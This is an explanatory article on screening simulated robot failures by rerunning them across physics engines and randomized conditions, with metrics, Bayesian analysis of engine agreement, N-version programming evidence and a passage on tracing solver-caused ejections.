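# Screening simulated robot failures across physics engines and randomized conditions before hardware trials

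## What is screened and how a screen is scored

Engineers usually test a robot policy, the program that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands, in simulation before they run it on a machine. Simulated trials are cheap and break nothing, so a search program can try thousands of scenes and return hundreds of candidate failures. A candidate failure is a scene and starting condition in which the policy failed in simulation and which could be tried on a real robot. Many of these failures would not happen on a real robot. They are called simulator artifacts, and they come from the simulator's approximation of contact, its object models or its rule for what counts as success. Trials on a real robot take staff time and wear out parts, so a laboratory has good reason to sort its candidates first.

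A screen sorts candidate failures by rerunning each one in simulation under changed conditions (another physics engine, other friction, other lighting, other random numbers) and applying a pass rule for choosing which candidates to test on the robot. A candidate persists if the failure recurs in the reruns at or above a stated frequency. Changing the simulator is meant to eliminate faults peculiar to one simulator while preserving real weaknesses of the policy. However, a failure may persist because two simulators share a mistake, and a real one may vanish because the second simulator gets something wrong that the first got right.

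### A can that leaves its basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode that could be a typical candidate for screening. In one task from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, a simulated two-armed robot has to place a can in a basket. The policy, a model named LingBot-VA, sets the can down inside the basket and opens the gripper. Within one simulation step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot touches it, and the can flies out. The success check finds no can in the basket, so the benchmark records a failure.

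Nobody can tell from that record alone what went wrong. The policy may have let go too early or in the wrong place, which is the kind of failure the search is meant to find. Or the contact solver, the part of the physics engine that computes the forces between touching bodies, may have thrown the can out. In this case it did, and Zhou and colleagues traced the ejection to an overlap that the engine reported between two bodies that were not touching. The object mesh can also cause a failure, because engines compute collisions on simplified shapes, and the can may hit a piece of basket wall that is absent from the rendered image. Finally, the policy may misjudge the rim of the basket in the rendered image, which is the policy's own error but might never happen with a real camera.

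The scoring rule can also produce a failure. RoboTwin's success checks depend partly on how far the policy had commanded the gripper to open, which is not part of the physics state. When Zhou and colleagues replayed twelve failures of a bowl-stacking task without restoring that value, only seven were still scored as failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines the opposite error, false successes. It gives every simulated episode both a success flag that is easy to compute from the robot's own joint readings and a label for the true outcome, based on the positions of the objects.

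Finally, a failure can also be due to chance. LingBot-VA ran the can task three times, and 15 of the 37 scenes succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Some of this variation comes from the policy, which samples its actions, and some can come from the software around it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the Gazebo simulator is non-deterministic and that the time a neural network needs to process an image varies with the computer's load, so the same command can reach the robot slightly earlier or later.

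A policy seed is the random number that fixes the sampled actions of a stochastic policy. With a different policy seed, the same policy may move differently in the same scene. A training seed fixes the randomness during learning, so changing it produces a different policy with its own failures. Benchmarks use a third seed to lay out the scene. A screen varies the policy seed because it checks for failures in the particular policy that the robot will run.

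### What a physics engine does in one time step

Wong, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, separate the physics engine, which computes how bodies move, from the simulation platform around it, which adds rendering, sensors, robot models and tasks. MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet are physics engines; Gazebo and Isaac Sim are platforms. An engine advances in steps of a few milliseconds, and at every step it has to satisfy an equation of motion. In the notation of MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of that engine's manual, it reads

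M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

where M holds the masses and inertias, a the accelerations, c gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ the motor and other applied forces, and f the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints.

The engine first uses the joint positions to compute where every body is. It then finds pairs of shapes that touch or nearly touch, and records a point, a direction and a distance for each contact. The distance is negative if the shapes overlap. Next it computes how everything would accelerate if there were no contact. The solver then finds the forces f that correct this motion, and the engine updates velocities and positions. Everything except f follows from textbook mechanics, and the engines differ mainly in how they compute f.

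For rigid bodies, the standard law of contact has two parts. Under Signorini's condition, bodies do not overlap, and a contact can push but not pull, and only when the gap is zero. Coulomb's law limits friction to a coefficient μ times the pushing force, and when surfaces slide, friction takes that maximum value and opposes the sliding. Imposing both exactly leads to a nonconvex problem, and solvers have no general guarantee of finding its solution. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that regularized convex versions of the problem always have a unique solution that solvers can reach, but they introduce physical artifacts. Every engine in common use makes some compromise, and the compromise varies between engines.

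MuJoCo treats contact as soft: bodies may overlap a little, and a force like that of a damped spring pushes them apart over several steps. PhysX by default treats contact as hard and removes an overlap within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. If the can overlaps the basket wall by 20 millimetres and a step lasts 4 milliseconds, removing the overlap in one step takes a speed of 5 metres per second, while spreading the removal over 40 milliseconds takes 0.5 metres per second. The difference hardly matters for a can resting on the basket floor, but it does when an overlap appears that should not be there.

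Neither choice is simply correct. The MuJoCo manual justifies soft contact on physical grounds, since all materials deform and the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft by design. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, identifies two errors of opposite sign in MuJoCo's model. A loaded contact sinks in, and a sliding contact carries force across a small gap. In this family of models, the gap is about the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a 4-millisecond step, a coefficient of 0.5 and a slide of 10 centimetres per second, the gap is 0.2 millimetres, which is negligible for a can but perhaps less so for a peg in a tight hole. Users can also make the two engines behave more alike. PhysX has offered optional spring-like contact since version 5.1, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, and MuJoCo users can shorten the time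 over which overlaps disappear.

Engines also differ in how they model friction. Coulomb's friction limit is the same in all directions, so the permitted forces form a round cone. Many engines replace the cone with a pyramid, which is easier to compute, but *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) explains that this biases friction forces towards the pyramid's corners. MuJoCo offers both shapes. PhysX groups contact points into patches and applies friction at no more than two points per patch, and the older of its two solvers handles the two sliding directions separately. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* mentions reports that joint friction differs between the two solvers. A friction coefficient of 0.5 may therefore give different grip in two simulators. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) shows the effect on a four-legged robot with an arm. Under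 the same policy, the robot's body oscillated in the PhysX-based Isaac Gym, while its feet slid in MuJoCo. Raising one MuJoCo friction setting almost stopped the sliding, but the paper attributes this improvement to unrealistic traction.

Collision detection is fast for convex bodies, which have no hollows or dents. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. The hull of a basket is solid, so no can could enter it. Users therefore cut hollow objects into convex pieces. In the stress test of Zhou and colleagues, the can has 22 pieces and the basket has 54. The rendered image still shows the original mesh, so the basket the policy sees differs slightly from the one the can collides with.

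### The screen as a procedure

No standard protocol exists, but a complete screen would go through these steps.

1. Save whatever fixes the episode: the starting state, the policy and its seed, the software versions. Run the candidate again in the original engine, first with the same policy seed and then with others. If the failure hardly ever returns even here, chance is the likely cause.
2. Rebuild the scene in a second engine with the same collision pieces, masses and inertias. Zhou and colleagues did this for the can and basket when they moved them from PhysX to MuJoCo, and they kept the 4-millisecond step as well, although their rebuilt scene contained no robot.
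3. Match the controllers and the timing: how stiffly the motors follow a command, how often the policy acts, how many physics steps fall between two actions. Wong and colleagues cite an assembly task in which a policy succeeded on the real robot half the time when the simulator had modelled noise and interpolation in the actuation, and never when it had not.
4. Let the policy choose its actions afresh. The recorded motor commands are of little use in a new engine, because small numerical differences grow quickly at contacts and the two trajectories soon separate.
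5. Redraw the contact parameters, that is, friction, stiffness, damping and the speed at which overlaps disappear, from ranges that are plausible for the real objects. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that some physical properties are hard to measure and change over time, so a single "true" value is rarely available.
6. Vary the images (lighting, textures, camera position) and leave the physics alone.
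7. Repeat every condition over several policy seeds, count the failures, and apply the pass rule.

Two engines, five draws of contact parameters, two sets of images and five policy seeds already make 100 reruns per candidate. The pass rule turns those 100 outcomes into one verdict. It could require a failure in at least half the runs in each engine, in at least one run in each engine, or in every run. Requiring a failure in every run would reject almost any failure that depends on the exact friction, including real ones. The laboratory has to fix the rule before anyone sees the hardware results, because with 100 outcomes per candidate it is easy to find some rule that would have predicted them. A candidate that fails in every simulator tried is called a simulator-agnostic failure, but this alone does not show that the failure occurs in reality.

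Some studies change several parts of the simulation at once. *SimEX* (2026) uses a second simulator as a stand-in for the physical robot, and its paired simulators differ in physics, contact solver, object models, rendering and parameters. This may be enough to accept or reject a candidate failure, but learning why one did not recur in the second simulator requires changing these things separately.

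The rebuild in steps 2 and 3 is the weak point of the procedure, because a mistake there looks like disagreement between engines. In *∇Mimic* (2026), humanoid policies from a training method called InstantTrack scored 0.87 in the simulator they came from and 0.75 in a second one. The drop came almost entirely from self-collisions, which stop the robot's limbs from passing through one another and were switched on only in the second version of the robot. Switching them on in the engine MuJoCo Warp alone also gave 0.75. When the final ∇Mimic policies ran in both engines with an identical robot model, their scores differed by at most 0.001.

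Parameters can also be mistranslated between engines. The Newton engine can export scenes to MuJoCo, and its *MuJoCo Integration* specifies that the stiffness and damping of joint limits are passed as negative numbers, because MuJoCo interprets positive ones as a time constant and a damping ratio. Without the minus sign, a stiffness of 1,000 becomes a time constant of 1,000 seconds. Sometimes the second engine needs components that the first did not have. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton, which required a separate arm controller and a layer that checked for contact on both sides of the handle. Because a standardized lift took over after that check, the test can show whether the policy finds and grips the handle in both engines, but not whether the mug would have slipped during the lift.

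Running scenes in which the policy succeeded through the same reruns is a simple control that catches the larger mistakes in the rebuild. If the rebuilt task has become impossible, for example because the basket is now solid, these scenes will fail too, and every candidate will appear to persist. A rebuild that makes the task too easy is harder to spot, because the control scenes still succeed and only the candidate failures disappear.

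### Four outcomes and three measures

Suppose the laboratory tries every candidate on the robot, including those the screen rejected. Each candidate then falls into one of four cells.

| | Fails on hardware | Succeeds on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the screen | a | b |
| Does not pass | c | d |

The reproduction rate is the share of candidates tried on hardware that fail there, with failure judged by a rule stated in advance. It is a / (a + b) among candidates that pass the screen and (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) among all candidates. Enrichment is the first rate divided by the second, and measures how many times more likely a candidate that passes the screen is to fail on hardware than one picked at random. The discard rate, c / (a + c), is the share of real failures that the screen rejects.

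These quantities hang together. If the screen passes a share s of all candidates, then

enrichment = (1 − discard rate) / s

A screen that passes a quarter of the candidates at random should keep about a quarter of the real failures, which gives an enrichment of 1. The reproduction rate cannot exceed 100%, so if half of all candidates fail on hardware, no screen can achieve an enrichment above 2.

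A high reproduction rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a screen works. The following table has invented numbers for two laboratories, each with 100 candidates.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that fail on hardware | 78 | 25 |
| Candidates that pass the screen | 40 | 25 |
| Of these, fail on hardware | 32 | 20 |
| Reproduction rate after the screen | 80% | 80% |
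| Reproduction rate of all candidates | 78% | 25% |
| Enrichment | 1.03 | 3.2 |
| Discard rate | 59% | 20% |

Both laboratories could report that four out of five failures that passed the screen reproduced on the robot. But the screen more than tripled the number of real failures confirmed per hour of robot time in laboratory B, while in laboratory A it discarded 46 real failures and had almost no other effect.

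Real figures can mislead in the same way. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared the verdicts of one simulator, without any screen, with the behaviour of a small wheeled robot. Of 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) also occurred on the hardware. But the hardware failed in 86 of all 120 comparisons (72%), so its failure rate when the simulation failed was only 1.3 times its overall rate. The simulator also missed 28 of the 86 hardware failures.

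Laboratories are least inclined to fill cells c and d, because that means using robot time on candidates the screen has just rejected. Without those cells, they can't calculate enrichment or the discard rate. Testing a random sample of the rejected candidates is a workable compromise, but the estimate is noisy. If laboratory B tried 15 of its 75 rejected candidates and saw one fail, its best estimate would be five real failures among the 75, which happens to be correct, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run up to about 24.

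### Failing once and failing often

All of this assumes that a candidate either fails on hardware or does not, but in practice repeated trials of the same candidate give mixed results. The physical failure frequency is the share of those trials that end in failure, and evaluators have to decide what frequency counts as a reproduction.

With three trials per candidate, a candidate whose true failure frequency is 10% fails at least once 27% of the time, at least twice about 3% of the time, and in all three trials 0.1% of the time. For a candidate that fails half the time, the figures are 88%, 50% and 13%. Whether a rule requires one, two or three failures can therefore change the reproduction rate a lot, even with the same robot, policy and screen. Published rules vary widely. *RoboBuilder* (2026), in which AI agents design robots that people then build, gives each physical robot up to three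 tries and counts it as working if any try reaches the goal, so a robot fails only if every try does.

Almost any method of choosing scenes scores well under the "at least once" rule. If a policy drops the can in 10% of trials regardless of the scene, about 65% of random scenes would "reproduce" a failure within ten trials. Almost none would if the rule required failure in most of the ten. This is another reason to compare screened candidates with unscreened ones under the same rule and number of trials.

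A rule that counts a failure as reproduced only if it occurs in most trials can miss infrequent failures that still matter. A robot that places 200 cans a day and drops 5% of them makes ten mistakes daily, but under this rule that candidate would count as not reproduced. It is better to report the failure frequency and the number of trials, and apply a threshold afterwards. The rule should also specify which failure counts. If the simulated can shot out of the basket and the real one slipped from the gripper on the way there, both trials end with a can on the floor, but the hardware trial has not reproduced the simulated failure.

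## What agreement between simulators is worth in theory

Screening assumes that a failure is more likely to be real if it recurs in a second physics engine. Under Bayes' rule, how much more likely depends on how often real failures recur there and how often artifacts do.

Call a candidate real if it fails on hardware under the laboratory's rule, and an artifact otherwise (this lumps in the failures that were due to chance). Let r be the share of candidates that are real, p the probability that a real one persists in the second engine, and a the probability that an artifact does. Real failures that persist then make up a share r p of all candidates, and artifacts that persist make up (1 − r) a, so the reproduction rate among the candidates that persist is

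r p / (r p + (1 − r) a)

The same rule is simpler in odds. Before the rerun, the odds that a candidate is real are r to (1 − r). If the candidate persists, those odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, p / a. In an engine where nearly every candidate persists, this ratio is close to 1, so agreement is almost no evidence that a candidate is real.

Further engines multiply the odds by p / a again if they are independent checks. Independence here means that, among real failures, the result in one engine does not help to predict the result in the next, and that the same holds among artifacts. After a candidate has persisted in n engines, the probability that it is real is

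r pⁿ / (r pⁿ + (1 − r) aⁿ)

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate failures, of which 30% are real and the rest are artifacts. Suppose also that a real failure persists in each engine with probability 0.8 and an artifact with probability 0.3. The engine used to find the failures does not count, since every candidate failed there.

| Engines in which a candidate must persist | Real failures left | Artifacts left | Reproduction rate | Discard rate |
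|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0% |
| One | 240 | 210 | 53% | 20% |
| Two | 192 | 63 | 75% | 36% |
| Three | 154 | 19 | 89% | 49% |

Requiring a failure to appear in all three engines nearly triples the reproduction rate but discards about half the real failures. A laboratory with more candidates than it has robot time to test might accept that loss.

### When artifacts have a common cause

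Now suppose 20% of the artifacts persist in every engine because all the engines share the mistake that causes them. The other 80% persist in each engine with probability 0.125, which keeps the average at 0.3. Real failures behave as before.

| Engines in which a candidate must persist | Real failures left | Artifacts left | Reproduction rate | Discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 240 | 210 | 53% | 20% |
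| Two | 192 | 149 | 56% | 36% |
| Three | 154 | 141 | 52% | 49% |

Adding a third engine removes 38 real failures and only 8 artifacts. Of the 149 artifacts left after two engines, 140 appear in every engine, so adding more engines cannot remove them, while each added engine still discards a fifth of the remaining real failures. A fourth engine would lower the share of remaining failures that are real to 47%, and with eight engines it would be below the laboratory's starting share of 30%.

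Adding another engine raises the reproduction rate only if, among the candidates that have persisted so far, real failures are more likely than artifacts to persist again. The third engine in this example does not raise the rate, because the probability of persisting again is 80% for a real failure and 95% for an artifact.

The example slightly understates the value of screening, because real failures probably have common causes too. A policy that closes the gripper beside the can will fail in any engine. If 60% of real failures persist in every engine and the rest persist half the time, the average chance of persisting is still 0.8, but the reproduction rates after one, two and three engines become 53%, 59% and 58%. The third engine then barely changes the reproduction rate but still discards 15 real failures.

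In both examples, an artifact persists in any single engine 30% of the time, so testing the engines one at a time can't show whether their errors are independent or share a cause. That requires running the same candidates in both engines. Of 100 candidates known to be artifacts, about 9 should persist in both engines if the errors are independent, compared with about 21 in the example with a shared mistake.

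### What physics engines share

Physics engines have a lot in common. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compares three simulators and assumes that they compute rigid-body motion identically until something touches. Even in contact, where they differ, they approximate the same laws. *Contact Models in Robotics* lists these as Signorini's condition, Coulomb's law, and the maximum dissipation principle, by which friction removes as much energy as it can. An artifact of one engine's approximation therefore has a fair chance of disappearing in another engine, but an artifact of the shared laws is likely to appear in both.

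Coulomb's friction law is itself a simplification. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) notes that researchers have proposed many empirical alternatives, but that robotics mostly uses the simplest version and treats contact as occurring at single points. The paper's own model learns from observed contacts and does not assume that friction is equal in all directions or always opposes the motion. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) lists several simulators with different contact methods and notes that all are designed mainly for rigid bodies, which limits their use for soft, deformable robots.

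When the laboratory rebuilds the scene for each engine, it adds more elements that the engines have in common. The mistakes in this table are hypothetical, but any of them could recur in every engine.

| Shared part | Example of a mistake that would recur |
|---|---|
| Robot description file, which lists links, joints and masses | A gripper entered at half its weight |
| Object meshes and the convex pieces cut from them | A basket rim 5 millimetres too high |
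| Motor model | Motors that respond without delay |
| Rigid bodies | A thin basket wall that never bends |
| Coulomb friction | Rubber fingertips that grip equally well in every direction |
| The tester's scene and success check | A can placed where no user would put it |

If a laboratory copies the collision pieces, masses and motor settings exactly into the second engine, it can attribute a disagreement to the engines. But agreement then shows only that the failure did not require the first engine's solver, and any error in the copied pieces will be present in both engines. If the laboratory instead rebuilds the scene from new measurements and a new mesh, agreement is stronger evidence that the failure is real, but disagreement is harder to explain. A laboratory could do both in turn, starting with the exact copy and making a new mesh only for failures that recur in it.

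Two engines that err in opposite directions are even better than two that err independently. MuJoCo and PhysX may be such a pair, since PhysX's hard contacts are more likely to eject an object suddenly and MuJoCo's soft contacts are more likely to let a loaded object sink in. Suppose artifacts that persist in one engine persist in the other only 10% of the time, with all other numbers as in the first example. Two engines would then give a reproduction rate of 90%, about the same as three independent engines, but would discard 36% of the real failures, compared with 49% for the three.

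### Programs written separately

Software engineers have studied for decades whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all versions run on the same input, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

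The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. Some pairs overlapped heavily. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of common failures would have been 0.3.

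Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these errors. One of their hypotheses is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places. In a physics engine, contact is an obvious candidate for such a part.

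Knight and Leveson acknowledged the limits of their result. It concerns one small program, and it shows only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that the method fails. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

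*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across different AI systems and all three languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle that encloses them.

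Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted an input as failed if at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed more than 10,000 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. However, the worst 5% of groups all failed 419 times, which suggests that voting had removed the individual mistakes and left a set of shared ones.

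The analogy with screening is loose, but most of the differences suggest that the engines are less independent than the students' programs. The students worked from one specification and shared no code, whereas a laboratory deliberately gives its engines the same meshes, masses and success check. But the overlap between engines is easier to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for programs that must almost never fail, because their failures are too rare to count. Artifacts persist across engines often enough to count, so a laboratory that has tried a hundred or so on hardware could estimate the overlap fairly well.

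### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science call this kind of inference robustness analysis and have debated it for sixty years. The population biologist Richard Levins observed in 1966 that all models in his field contain false simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", so he proposed studying the same problem with several models and trusting what they have in common.

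*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates the idea with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, the two populations rise and fall forever. These cycles disappear when the model includes a limit on how many prey the habitat can support, so they were a product of the simplification. The simplest model also shows that a pesticide that kills both species increases the number of prey relative to predators, and this result still holds with a limit on prey and also when each predator can eat only so much. The cycles are like a simulated robot failure that disappears in a second physics engine because it was an artifact of the first, while the pesticide result is like a failure that occurs in both engines.

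In 1993, as Weisberg reports their argument, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models guarantees a true result only when the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true. If the modeller knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way, they argued, agreement provides no evidence at all. Physics engines are known to be false, because every one of them makes compromises in how it models contact.

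The Bayesian calculation partly answers this. Agreement is evidence whenever real failures persist more often than artifacts do, even if no engine is exactly right. But estimating the values 0.8 and 0.3 requires comparisons with hardware, because agreement alone does not determine them. Orzack and Sober are therefore right that running more models is no substitute for observation.

Weisberg's own reply reaches a similar conclusion. In his account, robustness analysis identifies a conditional statement: other things being equal, if a system has the structure that the models share, it will show the result. Confidence in this statement comes from earlier evidence that the mathematics can represent systems of this kind, not from the analysis itself. When a simulated can persistently falls out of a basket, the conditional is that a real can will fall if the objects are rigid, Coulomb's friction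 law holds and the meshes are right. These conditions are reasonable to assume for a steel can in a stiff basket. For a cloth bag, agreement among three engines would add little, because their shared assumption of rigid bodies is wrong.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes each reading and different scales are unlikely to have the same defect. Models have no such causal link to what they represent. They also share core assumptions, so a result in one model makes the same result in the next more likely, even for someone who already knows what happens in reality. Harris concludes that the independence some defenders of robustness analysis rely on is unattainable.

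*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but argues that agreement can raise confidence a little without any independence, while high confidence requires every false assumption to be independent. The two examples above fit this distinction, since one engine raises the reproduction rate from 30% to 53% in both, but only independent engines raise it to 89%. Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, also defend robustness analysis on Bayesian grounds, and they identify cases in which it reduces confirmation. The third engine in the example with a shared mistake is such a case.

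Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* discusses a more recent objection, from a 2025 paper by McLoone, Orzack and Sober. They argue that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the fact that a given model implies a given result, because that fact is a logical truth. Lehtinen replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. This reply seems sufficient for simulation, where nobody can foresee the outcome of a thousand time steps with contact.

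Lehtinen's rules also show which parts of a simulation a rerun tests. If a result appears without some component, the modeller should no longer consider that component necessary for it. Every component that stayed in place becomes a more likely cause, including the false ones. So if a failure persists after a change of solver, the policy is more likely to be the cause, but so are the mesh and the motor model.

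### Pass rules

With three engines, the laboratory has to decide how much agreement to require. The table applies several rules to the two examples, first assuming that artifacts are independent and then that 20% of them persist in every engine. The discard rate is the same under both assumptions because it depends only on the real failures.

| A candidate passes if it persists in | Reproduction rate, independent artifacts | Reproduction rate, shared mistake | Discard rate |
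|---|---|---|---|
| All three engines | 89% | 52% | 49% |
| At least two of three | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least one of three | 39% | 48% | 1% |

If the artifacts are independent, requiring all three engines to agree gives by far the highest reproduction rate. If the engines share a mistake, requiring two of three is better on both measures. A laboratory that doesn't know which case applies has good reason to prefer two of three, because that rule's reproduction rate is nearly the same in both. It takes more robot time, since about 420 to 430 of the 1,000 candidates pass, compared with 173 to 295 under the stricter rule. The right choice also depends on how serious a missed failure would be. For self-driving car tests, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, consider simulated failures that never happen on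 the road tolerable but missed hazards catastrophic, which favors a looser rule.

All these rules first reduce the reruns in each engine to a yes or no. A product rule instead multiplies the failure frequencies. Digital siblings, a method for testing driving software in two simulators, does this. A candidate that fails in 90% of runs in two engines and 10% in the third scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08, slightly less than one that fails in 45% of runs in all three (0.09). An average would reverse that ranking. The product thus favors consistency across engines, but it also gives low scores to real failures that are infrequent. A candidate that fails half the time in three engines, and would fail half the time on the robot too, scores only 0.125.

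The product is also zero whenever any one engine shows no failures. With five runs per engine, a candidate that fails 30% of the time in every engine has a 42% chance of showing no failures in at least one of three engines. A laboratory can reduce this effect by adding one failure and one success to each engine's count before computing the frequencies.

A weighted score gives more influence to engines that discriminate better. For independent engines, Bayes' rule supplies the weights. An engine in which the candidate persists adds log(p / a), and one in which it doesn't adds log((1 − p) / (1 − a)). With the assumed numbers, these are +0.98 and −1.25, so one disagreement outweighs one agreement. The score then translates into a probability that the candidate is real:

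| Engines in which the candidate persists | Independent artifacts | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 89% | 52% |
| Exactly two | 47% | 83% |
| Exactly one | 9% | 15% |
| None | 1% | 1% |

In the shared-mistake column, a candidate that persists in only two engines is more likely to be real than one that persists in all three. In this example, artifacts with a common cause appear in all three engines, so a candidate missing from one engine cannot be such an artifact. The effect is weaker if real failures also have common causes. With the earlier numbers for that case, the probability that a candidate is real is 66% if it persists in two engines and 58% if it persists in three.

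Adding up the weights as if the engines were independent would always rank the unanimous candidates first. In the extreme case where the second engine is a copy of the first, it adds no information and the reproduction rate stays at 53%, but the score would imply 75%. Laboratories therefore have to estimate the weights from the engines' joint results on candidates with known hardware outcomes, including some that the screen rejected.

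More runs in the same engine do not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and real failure rates to sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the sampling errors but leave the bias unchanged. If a contact solver ejects the can whenever the gripper opens, testing fifty policy seeds will only reproduce the failure.

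### Why a search favours simulator errors

The 30% share of real candidates in the examples so far was an assumption. The actual share depends on how the laboratory found the candidates, and searching for the worst simulated outcomes tends to lower it.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the mirror image of this problem, in which an optimizer looks for the best policy. It tries policies in n simulated worlds with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and other parameters, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let J(θ) be the expected score of the policy with parameters θ over all such worlds, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n worlds drawn. The simulation optimization bias is

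E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where E is the average over repeated draws of the n worlds, and both maxima run over all policies. The bias cannot be negative, for a simple reason. The winner in the sample scores at least as well there as the truly best policy does, and the truly best policy's sample score is correct on average. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even though the score of any policy fixed in advance is unbiased.

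Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus and shoots its passenger straight up. The passenger can adjust only the extension of the spring and wants to fly as low as possible. If the only earlier trial took place on Mars, the passenger chooses the setting that gives a height of zero there and expects not to fly. On Venus, where the spring is different, the same setting sends the passenger upwards. With more trials, the passenger can take both planets into account. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never grows as the number of sampled worlds increases.

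A failure search biases scores in the opposite direction from a policy search. It varies the scene and keeps the lowest scores, so the worst scene it finds looks worse on average than it really is. Suppose that the simulated severity of a failure is the true severity plus a simulator error, and that the two vary independently between scenes with the same normal distribution. Among scenes whose simulated severity is 3 units above average, the true severity then accounts for 1.5 units on average and the error for the other 1.5. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true severity, the error accounts for 2.4 of the 3 units on average.

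Contact errors can be much more extreme than a normal distribution would predict. When a policy misplaces a can, the can usually stays within reach of the basket, but the ejected can in RoboTwin reached 22 metres per second. A search that ranks scenes by the can's final distance from the basket would return ejections first, and would find more of them the longer it ran. A search that counts every failure equally is less affected by these errors, although it will still favour regions where the simulator often fails.

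A second engine helps here because the search did not select scenes for that engine's errors. In the example with equal variation, suppose the two engines share half of the error variance. Scenes that score 3 in the first engine would then average 2.25 in the second and 1.5 on hardware, so the drop between engines would show only half of the total error.

Even this benefit disappears if the laboratory feeds the second engine's results back into the search, for example by looking for scenes that score badly in both engines. The search will then exploit the errors of both, especially those they share. An engine meant to screen candidates should therefore not be used in the search that produces them.

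## Evidence from tracing simulated failures to the contact solver

A laboratory can sometimes prove without a robot that a candidate failure is a simulation artifact, by tracing the episode step by step to its cause. Zhou and colleagues did this on five benchmarks with SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation script. They found that in some tasks, the contact solver had thrown an object in nearly all the failures.

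### How SimuGuard traces a failure

At every physics step, SimuGuard records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and every contact with its impulse and depth. Video would miss an ejection, which lasts one step and falls between two camera frames. Recording slows the simulation but does not change its results. In one check, all 59 object trajectories were identical with and without recording.

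A detector then searches the recording in three stages. The first selects objects that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, are moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within a single step. The object must also travel at least 4 centimetres in the next 240 milliseconds, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container. The second stage removes ordinary falls. An object that has dropped by a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the detector keeps an event only if the object exceeds 1.5 times that speed, which is 2.1 metres per second after a 10-centimetre drop. The third stage removes objects that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot's base pushes across the floor.

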